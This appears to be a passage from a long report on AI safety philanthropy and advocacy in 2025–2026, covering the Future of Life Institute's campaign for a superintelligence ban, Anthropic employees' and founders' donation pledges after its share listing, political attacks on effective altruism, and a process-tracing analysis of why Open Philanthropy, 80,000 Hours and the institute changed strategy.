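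Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to implement. The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement as a first step. He argued that it shows how many people care, and that experts can work out a plan afterward. Ball's objection to the safety condition surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo assumed the institute had included it as a concession to people like Ball.

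One such plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded it. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make the limits on computation useless.

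This plan supports Ball's view that a real prohibition would demand much more than the statement suggests. MIRI's team admits that the plan would mean giving up useful technology, impose costs on industry, end America's lead in AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. But the United States and China would each verify what the other was doing, so no single body would hold unchecked power, though smaller countries would have less protection.

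The plan also depends on China taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Aguirre thinks both governments could decide to stop for selfish reasons, because an AI that escaped control would end the Chinese Communist Party's rule as well as the American government's. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, pointed to an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command. That promise was much easier to make, since each country already has its own reasons to keep people in charge of its weapons. Aguirre concedes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted. His proposal therefore depends on both governments believing that control would fail, which many AI researchers have not accepted.

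Some critics worry more about lost benefits. Aguirre expects AI tools that stay under human control to provide most of these benefits. AlphaFold, for example, transformed the prediction of protein structures with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone could still benefit if humanity waited, though people who died in the meantime would not.

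How long a wait is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if companies go ahead now, s the chance if they wait, and L the share of the benefits lost by waiting. If a catastrophe would destroy all the benefits, waiting is better when

(1 − s) × (1 − L) > 1 − r

If waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 5%, it is worthwhile as long as it forfeits less than about 21% of AI's benefits. If it lowers the risk from 10% to 2%, the limit is about 8%. These limits include only the benefits of AI that a catastrophe would destroy, so anyone who also counts the lives lost should accept a longer wait. A person with a fatal illness might reasonably accept only a shorter one.

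### The 2026 campaign for public support

In his essay, Aguirre had written that what was missing was political and social will. He expected it to come from either intense advocacy or a serious disaster, and hoped for advocacy. The institute began advertising to the general public in February 2026. Its Protect What's Human campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). Each state would get an initial six- or seven-figure sum. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina.

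The campaign alone could cost up to $8 million, compared with the $5.3 million the institute spent on all its policy work and advocacy in 2024. The institute's announcement did not include a figure for lobbying.

The advertisements praised the workers who built America and said that machines cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a child right from wrong. They called for "commonsense" safety rules, not a prohibition on superintelligence. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, spoke in support of the campaign. Many voters already worry about jobs and children, so this message can reach people who would ignore a warning about extinction. But a state could pass strict rules on chatbots for children without slowing the development of superintelligence.

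A month later the institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. More than 700 public figures signed it. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) traces the campaign to a secret meeting in New Orleans, where about 90 leaders learned who else was coming only when they arrived. The institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing.

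In February 2026, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on the principles, asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). It reported that 83% agreed humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Few people would defend the opposite of either principle. Signatories who agree on them may still disagree about a bill that limits computation or makes a company pay damages.

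Later in 2026, more than 650 leaders and advocates attended the one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The institute also worked directly with conservatives and religious groups. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute's representatives visited Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical was about AI, and it published an evangelical thinker's essay on AI and work. It also opened a hub for lawsuits about AI and filed a brief in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI.

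The institute's newsletter grew from about 41,000 subscribers in March 2025 to 70,000 by mid-2026. But Vitalik Buterin distanced himself from the institute, citing its turn to cultural and political advocacy as one reason.

### The grants that remain

The Future of Life Institute still makes grants. It lists technical AI safety fellowships and a doctoral fellowship in US-China AI governance that it launched in 2024. It has also offered money for work on a global AI agreement, on how AI might concentrate power, and on making society more resilient.

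Other grants directly support its effort to reach the public. The Digital Media Accelerator pays people who make online content about AI's risks. One program helps religious groups express their hopes and fears about AI, and another helps organizations educate their members. A contest offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on *Keep the Future Human*. The institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, a news site about AI policy. Transformer disclosed this funding in its article on the October statement, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

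The AI Safety Index continued as well. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies, three more than in the first edition.

### The reasons the institute gave

The institute cited shorter timelines as one reason to act. Its press release for the October statement said that leading experts expected superintelligence in less than ten years, and Aguirre wrote that almost no experts could still believe smarter-than-human AGI was decades away. But the 2023 letter had already asked for an immediate stop, so shorter timelines alone do not explain why the institute went from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition with no end date.

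The institute also lost confidence in companies' promises. In the pause letter it had asked the labs to act first, but in the October statement it asked nothing of them. Aguirre complained that companies say they support reasonable regulation but then oppose nearly every proposal, including California's SB 1047. In December 2025 the institute announced that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments. When the White House set up a working group on AI in May 2026, Aguirre took it as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", according to the institute's *Communications* page.

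When it launched the advertisements, the institute said that large majorities in all five states, including many of President Trump's voters, supported regulating AI, and that politicians did not reflect their views. Public support is a reason to advertise in Iowa instead of writing another letter to the labs, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. For that, the institute relies on Aguirre's argument about control, which would justify a prohibition even if AGI were decades away and every company had kept its promises.

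## Donors from AI companies and political attacks, 2026

The Future of Life Institute accepts no money from companies trying to build AGI. In 2026, many other AI safety organizations hoped for donations from people who had become rich working at such a company. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff had promised to give away much of their stock. The company's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

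### From a pledge to a grant

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's donation program, through which they pledge some of their stock. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by a long-time employee and one for each share pledged by a newer one. Employees can put the shares into a donor-advised fund, which sells them and later pays the grants they recommend.

Most holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The restriction could end sooner, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Donor-advised funds also have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay in them long after they sell the shares.

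Anthropic's staff, the company itself, and its seven founders are the three sources of money. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The values below use the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Value | When the shares can move | What they might pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet | Nonprofits, or payments to particular groups of people |
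| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Whatever each employee chooses |
| Founders' pledges | About $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Undecided |

The figure for employees starts from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Anthropic would then add an average of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock would have to come from longer-serving employees.

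The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain source of money. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last price that private investors had paid. At the $83 listing price a few weeks later, the same pledges were worth $112 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders would lose little control by fulfilling their pledges, because a separate special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes.

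Much of this money may never reach AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, and the company has said its fund might help people whose work AI affects. At least one founder planned to give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children. Employees seem more likely to fund AI safety. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) cites reports that some of them intend to support organizations connected with effective altruism, but these could as easily be malaria charities as AI safety groups.

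### How much might arrive each year

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, calls this "napkin math". Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving similarly projected roughly $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that Berger's projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and OpenAI had not done so when Anthropic did.

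Both figures cover giving to every cause and would require far more money than Anthropic's fund and its employees could supply alone. The fund and the employees together held about $144 billion on November 23, enough for less than four years at $37 billion a year.

A rough estimate for AI safety needs two more numbers:

yearly safety grants = N × P × s × a

N is the number of shares that employees have pledged, plus Anthropic's match, and P is the share price. The fraction that donors pay out each year is s, and a is the fraction of those grants that goes to AI safety. TechCrunch's figures imply about 800 million shares. Suppose that donors pay out a tenth of the original value each year and that a tenth of the grants go to AI safety. At $87.64 a share, the result is

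800 million × $87.64 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ $700 million a year

This is about 70% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on technical safety, security and field-building in 2026. But the share that donors pay out each year and the share of that they give to safety are both guesses. If each is 5%, the estimate drops to $175 million. If they are 20% and 30%, it rises to $4.2 billion. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's share price, which swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading, but it depends more on what the employees decide to do.

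Past donors have often been slow to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make AI donors act with more urgency. Kumar Garg, whose organization matches funders with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money is hard in itself. Muehlhauser had similarly complained about the shortage of grantmakers in AI safety.

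Coefficient Giving increased its grants before the expected money arrived. In July 2026 it raised that year's support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, ten times the annual level it had set after its losses in 2022. On November 30 it and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the two funders expected much more money for such work in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wanted to have programs ready for those donors to expand.

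In September Coefficient Giving had also invited people to set up new funds for problems in global health and wellbeing, with grants from $200,000 to more than $50 million. It would judge applicants partly on whether they could later attract and spend $100 million or more from other donors. It described its extra giving in this area as a "temporary surge". Emily Oehlsen had given the prospect of new donors as one of two reasons to fund AI safety faster.

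### If AI companies lose most of their value

The FTX Future Fund had also encouraged people to plan around money that depended on one company's fortunes. In October 2026, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, raised the problem in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit. Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading developers will fall drastically in value or revenue, say by 80%, within two years.

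He collected comments from about five people. One, who was generally optimistic about the companies, reported that Claude had estimated the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested asking AI systems for a proper forecast, since they now forecast better than people do.

In the calculation above, an 80% fall would cut the share price to about $17.50 and yearly safety grants from $700 million to $140 million. A 10% chance of such a fall lowers the expected grants by only 8%, which a large funder could accept. For a nonprofit that has hired staff counting on those grants, the 10% chance of losing 80% of them matters more than the expected amount.

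Older funders could cushion the loss if their wealth came from outside AI, but Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were both heavily exposed to it. Chen had not measured their exposure, but both men invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, which also develops AI. The fall in Meta's share price in 2022 had already cost Open Philanthropy almost half its assets. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit would still have much less to give away after a crash.

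One of Chen's commenters said that some Anthropic employees believed a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, a slowdown would also make donors with no connection to AI poorer.

Another commenter wondered whether the loss would matter, since money for AI safety might be worth much less in that world. Under the logarithmic model that Open Philanthropy published in 2024, an 80% fall in funding makes the next dollar do five times as much good, so the work itself would have to become 80% less valuable to offset the effect.

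A crash caused by AI no longer improving might have that effect. It would not in an example Chen gave, where the government shuts Anthropic down in favor of a rival's AI. Safety donors would then lose most of their money while the danger stayed much the same. Coefficient Giving's preparations would suffer too, because it is helping organizations grow partly so that later donors can take over funding them.

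### Coefficient Giving's stake and the charge of conflicting interests

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support, in return for shares. In October 2026 it announced that it would normally give all such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation as soon as it received them. The Against Malaria Foundation said this was meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", since by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest in the funded companies.

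The decision shows that Coefficient Giving had acquired a stake in the industry and saw it as a problem for its policy work. Giving the shares away mostly solves that problem, but Coefficient Giving still has a weak interest in their value, because it has supported the foundation for 15 years and might need to give it less if the shares did well. The arrangement also covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments, not the Anthropic shares that Tuna and Moskovitz acquired separately.

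On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) published a broader accusation, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and calls for humanists to lead instead.

Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI program, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei was involved with effective altruism as early as 2008, although he has said he does not consider himself part of it. Stock (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that Anthropic asked one former employee, during his job interview, whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and that he was not sure whether the job depended on his answer.

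Stock, a critic of the movement, also suggests how such ties could affect people's judgment. Someone who aims at the general good can often convince themselves that an act serving their own interests also serves everyone else's. A nonprofit that hopes for grants from Anthropic's staff might sincerely conclude, without anyone at the company asking for silence, that criticizing Anthropic would do less good than the money.

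Luke Muehlhauser had answered an earlier form of this charge, writing as lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticized the companies, he wrote, and groups it had funded regularly proposed policies that nearly all of the companies seemed to oppose. He thought such public criticism was too rare, but also that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from people working for years behind the scenes.

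This is good evidence that a financial tie does not always prevent opposition, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. It is weaker evidence of what will happen once the companies' own employees are among the main donors. A Good Ventures grantee that attacked Anthropic was displeasing a company in which its funder had a stake, whereas a grantee of Anthropic's staff would be attacking its donors' employer and lowering the value of the stock they planned to give.

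Tallinn has accepted that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it, but he denies that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. Neither he nor Muehlhauser addresses Williams's other complaint, which concerns a willingness to hand the future to AI. That willingness is a matter of values, and a movement could have it without any funding from the industry.

### The Trump administration's attacks

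Complaints about effective altruism's influence in Washington came mostly from journalists, academics and watchdog groups in 2023, but in September 2026 they came from the government. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous".

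Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, connects the attacks with the administration's resistance to AI regulation. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just loudly warned about AI, and President Trump had rejected an international slowdown. His administration feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would sink the stock market. Chen worried about the same share prices.

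Effective altruism was a convenient target because opponents could portray its members as an out-of-touch elite and, by extension, portray worry about AI as an elite concern. In a 2024 survey, 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.

A White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, although Good Ventures withdrew from that area in 2024. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organizations tied to effective altruism were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

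Sacks was right that they wanted tougher regulation, as Muehlhauser had said openly, but that does not mean they had manufactured the public's concern. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and worry about AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The poll is not evidence that the attacks backfired, because AI companies' own leaders were also issuing warnings at about that time, but there was little sign that the attacks had reassured anyone.

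The administration took some of the concerns it associated with the movement seriously. In October a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The group also asked Michael to set up a way to report AI incidents. Muehlhauser had included incident reporting in his 2023 list of policy ideas.

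Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) saw the criticism as a chance to be more open, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He thought that people sometimes honestly misunderstood the movement's ideas, and that its members could better explain how they approach difficult tradeoffs. He also pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October as a sign of recovery after several hard years. CEA wanted to change how it spoke to the public but remained committed to many causes, and Robinson again insisted that effective altruism was not just AI safety.

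As evidence, he said that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. That is true of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2022, about 70% of which went to health and wellbeing. By 2026 the gap had narrowed. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about as much on AI safety as on GiveWell's recommendations, though it also made other health grants. The new commitments for 2027 and 2028 could widen the gap again.

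Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, saw less need for a new approach. Its head, Sjir Hoeijmakers, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, though eNCA quotes him as admitting that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

### Spending on the 2026 midterms

Wealth from AI companies also funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the campaign for the November 2026 congressional elections. Opponents of regulation organized first. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

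By October 2026 Leading the Future was struggling. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while pro-safety committees had become a major source of campaign money. They write for Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, but the donation figures come from official filings.

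Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. The gift was five times the maximum budget of the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign. Canelakes classes it as policy spending, and some of it may have paid for work other than elections. American law bars charities from supporting candidates, so employees who want to do so cannot use the stock they have pledged to charity.

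## Whether changed beliefs, money, politics or donors explain each change

Anthropic's 2026 support for Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, has several possible explanations. The company's leaders may have become more worried about AI, but they also had more money to give, and an election year offered more chances to influence politicians. The changes of strategy at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute are ambiguous in the same way. An organization's decisions depend on its beliefs, goals, money and opportunities. A change in any of these can lead to a new decision, so the decision alone doesn't reveal what the organization believes.

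### Different beliefs behind the same decision

Economists face this problem when they try to infer people's expectations from their behavior. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as a sign that people value fairness.

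A selfish proposer might offer half too. Suppose the proposer has $100 to divide and thinks an offer of $40 has a 40% chance of being accepted, $50 a 50% chance, and $60 a 60% chance. Offering $40 leaves $60 for the proposer, so it is worth 0.4 × $60 = $24 on average. Offering $50 is worth $25, and offering $60 is worth $24, so the best selfish choice is an even split. Manski combined two possible aims, one selfish and one fair, with three possible beliefs about how the other player would respond. Four of the six resulting proposers offered half.

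In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run a program on lead poisoning and public health rules. Its research kept strengthening the case for work on lead, but it later explained that staff postponed the search because they did not yet know their budget. The work got its own budget six months later. An outsider who saw only the delay might have concluded that the staff doubted the cause.

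Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities, or for a range if they cannot give an exact figure. Neither Open Philanthropy nor 80,000 Hours has published organization-wide probabilities from before and after its main changes, so outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence.

### Pressure from donors and openings in politics

According to resource dependence theory, organizations try to keep their funding while limiting their funders' control over them. *Testing the Strategic Response Model to Show Joint Effect of Resource Dependency* (AbouAssi and Tschirhart, 2022) tests a version of this theory on 49 environmental groups in Lebanon. Two Western government aid agencies had funded these groups for years, then moved their money to other subjects and invited the groups to apply again. Most groups had dealt with both agencies, so the study covers 91 responses.

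In 38 cases, the group applied with a project unrelated to the environment. In 29 it did not apply, and in 24 it proposed an environmental project that also suited the agency's new interests. Groups that depended heavily on an agency and had weak ties to its other grantees usually changed their work (67–78% of responses, depending on the measure of dependence). Groups with equally weak ties that depended little on the agency usually left (80–93%, though from only 10 to 15 responses). Dependent groups with strong ties proposed a compromise at least as often as they changed their work. The researchers found no group that simply did whatever its donor wanted.

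Donors can also redirect an organization within its own field. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that funders used their financial leverage to move the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, away from its campaign against lynching and mob violence and toward education. Francis dates this change to after 1930, and it led to a celebrated campaign against segregated schools. Someone who knew only about that campaign could easily think it had been the activists' first choice.

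Political opportunity theory instead explains activism by changes in the politics around a movement, such as the election of a sympathetic government. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, found that American civil rights activists between 1955 and 1985 founded more organizations when a Democrat was president and after the media paid more attention to civil rights. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, found more protest under divided government and when northern Democrats were strong. Protest declined as more Black politicians won seats in Congress, which gave the movement an easier way to exert influence.

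Political openings lead people to act partly by making success look more likely, so explanations based on politics and on beliefs overlap. When Open Philanthropy's staff decided that governments had become willing to regulate AI, they changed a belief about governments, but not necessarily about AI. The theory that political openings prompt action also explains little about why a campaign began if either a friendly or a hostile government can count as the cause. Meyer and Minkoff note that American antinuclear activists mobilized the public most easily when government policy was most hostile to them.

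### Four tests and what they can show

Beliefs are harder to test as causes than money is. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, points out that ideas are unusually difficult to measure and often occur together with other possible causes. Four tests can help to separate them:

1. Timing: did the organization change before or after the event that supposedly caused the change?
2. Direction: would the rival explanation have led to the same decision? If so, the decision cannot show which explanation is right.
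3. Cost: did the organization give up money, supporters or reputation? People who act on a belief at their own expense are more likely to hold it.
4. Comparison: did organizations with different funding make the same change? If so, one donor's wishes cannot explain all of them.

Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* emphasizes that the value of each piece of evidence depends on background knowledge. For example, a smaller audience would seriously hurt a nonprofit that relies on small donations from its readers, but it would hurt 80,000 Hours less because Open Philanthropy supplied most of that organization's money.

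*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives guidelines for expressing such judgments as probabilities. The central formula is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false.

80,000 Hours kept its focus on AGI in 2026 after moving its dates later, which is some evidence that the prospect of AGI by 2030 was not decisive in 2025. Here, "decisive" means that the organization would not have narrowed its focus without that prospect. To illustrate with invented numbers, an observer might start with even odds that it was decisive. If it was, there might still be a 60% chance that 80,000 Hours would keep the strategy, because it still considered 2030 plausible and a reversal would be disruptive. If it was not, the chance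 might be 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers the probability that the prospect was decisive from 50% to about 39%.

A reversal would have been much more informative. Under the same assumptions, its likelihood ratio would have been 0.40/0.05 = 8, raising the probability to about 89%.

An observer can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Three statements in one announcement, written by the same people on the same day, should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

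### The tests applied to four decisions

| | Open Philanthropy's plan to double catastrophic-risk spending, 2023 | Open Philanthropy's growth in technical safety grants, 2025 | 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's campaign against superintelligence, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The fall in assets, FTX's collapse and ChatGPT all came shortly before the plan | A new view of the research came before most of the grants | Forecasts had shortened, but a new chief executive had also arrived | The endowment came four years earlier |
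| Direction | Nearly every explanation favors a larger share for catastrophic risks | More money explains growth, but not a tripling | The main funder also wanted more work on AI | Politics could explain a campaign; donor pressure could not |
| Cost | Small for Open Philanthropy itself | An awkward admission by Berger | Some audience and goodwill, but no known loss of income | Up to $8 million for advertising |
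| Comparison | Unclear: the Future of Life Institute saw the same events but cut its grants in 2024 | Unclear: biosecurity grants also doubled, but under the same funder | The Centre for Effective Altruism had the same main funder and kept many causes | MIRI had separate funds and also called for a halt |
| Best-supported explanation | FTX's collapse, with some help from changed beliefs | A changed belief about research, along with more money and staff | An old belief about AI's importance, with the timing still unexplained | An old belief about control and a new distrust of companies |

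### The 2023 plan to double spending

Open Philanthropy started its review at the end of 2022, after its assets had fallen and just after FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out, so the timing cannot show which of these mattered most.

FTX's collapse could have justified expansion even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had changed their mind about AI. Under the logarithmic model, the next dollar spent on a field does k/(F + G) units of good, where F is Open Philanthropy's spending, G is everyone else's, and k reflects how important the field is. Let v be the good that the dollar could do elsewhere. Open Philanthropy should spend on the field until the two are equal, which gives

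F = k/v − G

Suppose that k/v is $500 million a year and other funders supply $300 million, so Open Philanthropy should give $200 million. If the other funders' giving falls to $100 million, Open Philanthropy should give $400 million, although k has not changed. If instead the other funders stay at $300 million and Open Philanthropy decides that the field is 40% more important, k/v rises to $700 million and it should again give $400 million, so an outsider would see its giving double in either case.

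Open Philanthropy's own losses reduce the effect. A poorer funder has to turn down better grants, so v rises. If v rose by a quarter, k/v would fall from $500 million to $400 million, and the loss of the other funders would justify Open Philanthropy giving $300 million, 50% more than before.

Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning when it reduced its funding for GiveWell's recommendations. One of its reasons was that GiveWell had attracted other large funders, who paid for many of the best opportunities. That could justify a cut even if Open Philanthropy's opinion of the charities had not changed.

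The plan also partly continued earlier growth. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, or at least 90% a year on average. To double over three years, they would need to grow only 26% a year. Open Philanthropy said its overall spending plans remained within the range it had given publicly over the years.

However, FTX's collapse cannot explain which gaps Open Philanthropy filled. Longview's nuclear weapons program also lost most of its expected money, and Open Philanthropy did not replace that money. Its preference for AI and biosecurity came from priorities it had held long before 2022.

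New beliefs about AI probably contributed. Berger wrote that rapid progress had made him think AI was more important, though some of his colleagues had expected that progress. When Moskovitz supported more spending on existential risks in early 2023, he mentioned the loss of the Future Fund and his shorter AI timelines. FTX's collapse would probably have been enough reason to spend more, but the new beliefs made the decision easier for people who had been less worried about AI.

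### The growth of 2025

More money was available in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% that year, and by March 2026 it said Good Ventures was eager to give faster. A year earlier, Berger had written that Good Ventures was approaching a level of spending that fit its founders' ambition to spend down their wealth. That ambition gives the founders a reason to increase grants regardless of what they believe about AI.

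An increase of 50% would have taken technical safety grants to only about $69 million. Biosecurity grants, which also address catastrophic risks, grew from $30 million to $65 million. If technical safety grants had grown at the same rate as biosecurity grants, they would have reached about $100 million. The roughly $57 million above that needs an explanation specific to technical research.

The staff said this was because better AI models had made safety experiments more useful. Their February 2025 request for proposals supports this explanation because they wrote it before making most of the grants. It favored experiments on existing models and set a higher bar for several kinds of theoretical work. Having more money to spend would not by itself explain that preference.

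Part of the increase was catching up after the hiring difficulties of 2024, when the team may have delayed some grants because it had too few people. Politics may also have contributed, because politicians had lost interest in AI safety rules during 2024, which made research look better compared with policy work.

Belief in shorter timelines explains less of the 2025 growth. Berger wrote in March 2026 that he had been struck by how accurate people with short timelines had been, over the past year and "especially the last couple of months", so much of his change of mind came after the request for proposals. Other staff may have changed their minds sooner, since one of the organization's goals for early 2025 was to prepare for short timelines.

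The head of a billion-dollar funder admitted that other people's forecasts had been much better than his. That must have been uncomfortable, which makes the admission more credible, but it also helped him explain to readers why AI deserved more money.

This decision is better evidence of a changed belief than the other Open Philanthropy decision. But the belief was mainly about which research could succeed, and even someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have held it.

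### 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years when it narrowed its focus in March 2025, and it says the decision did not reflect any change in values. Its ranking and values can therefore explain why it chose AI, but not why it stopped most new work on other problems in 2025. The main reason it gave was that AGI might arrive sooner than most of its staff had expected.

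A change of leadership may also explain the new focus. Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, and the staff had discussed the new focus for more than a year before they announced it. A new leader might have made the same choice even if the forecasts had not changed, especially after a long interim period in which ambitious planning was difficult.

80,000 Hours' announcement does not mention funders. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building program, had good reason to welcome the decision. However, no public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy asked 80,000 Hours to drop other problems, whereas the Lebanese groups changed their work after their donors had openly changed priorities. 80,000 Hours was also well connected to other grantees, and in Lebanon, dependent groups with such connections often negotiated.

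The best comparison is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which relied on the same Open Philanthropy program but confirmed in early 2025 that it would continue to cover many causes. The program's funding therefore did not force grantees to specialize in AI, though it may have made specializing easier for a grantee that already wanted to.

Funders can also shape a field by choosing grantees who already agree with them. 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016 and received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. That order suggests selection more than pressure, although eight years of support could have strengthened the organization's existing view.

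80,000 Hours lost some goodwill among people who work on other problems when it adopted the new focus, and probably lost some of its audience. The change did not put its main source of income at obvious risk, so these losses are only moderate evidence that conviction drove it.

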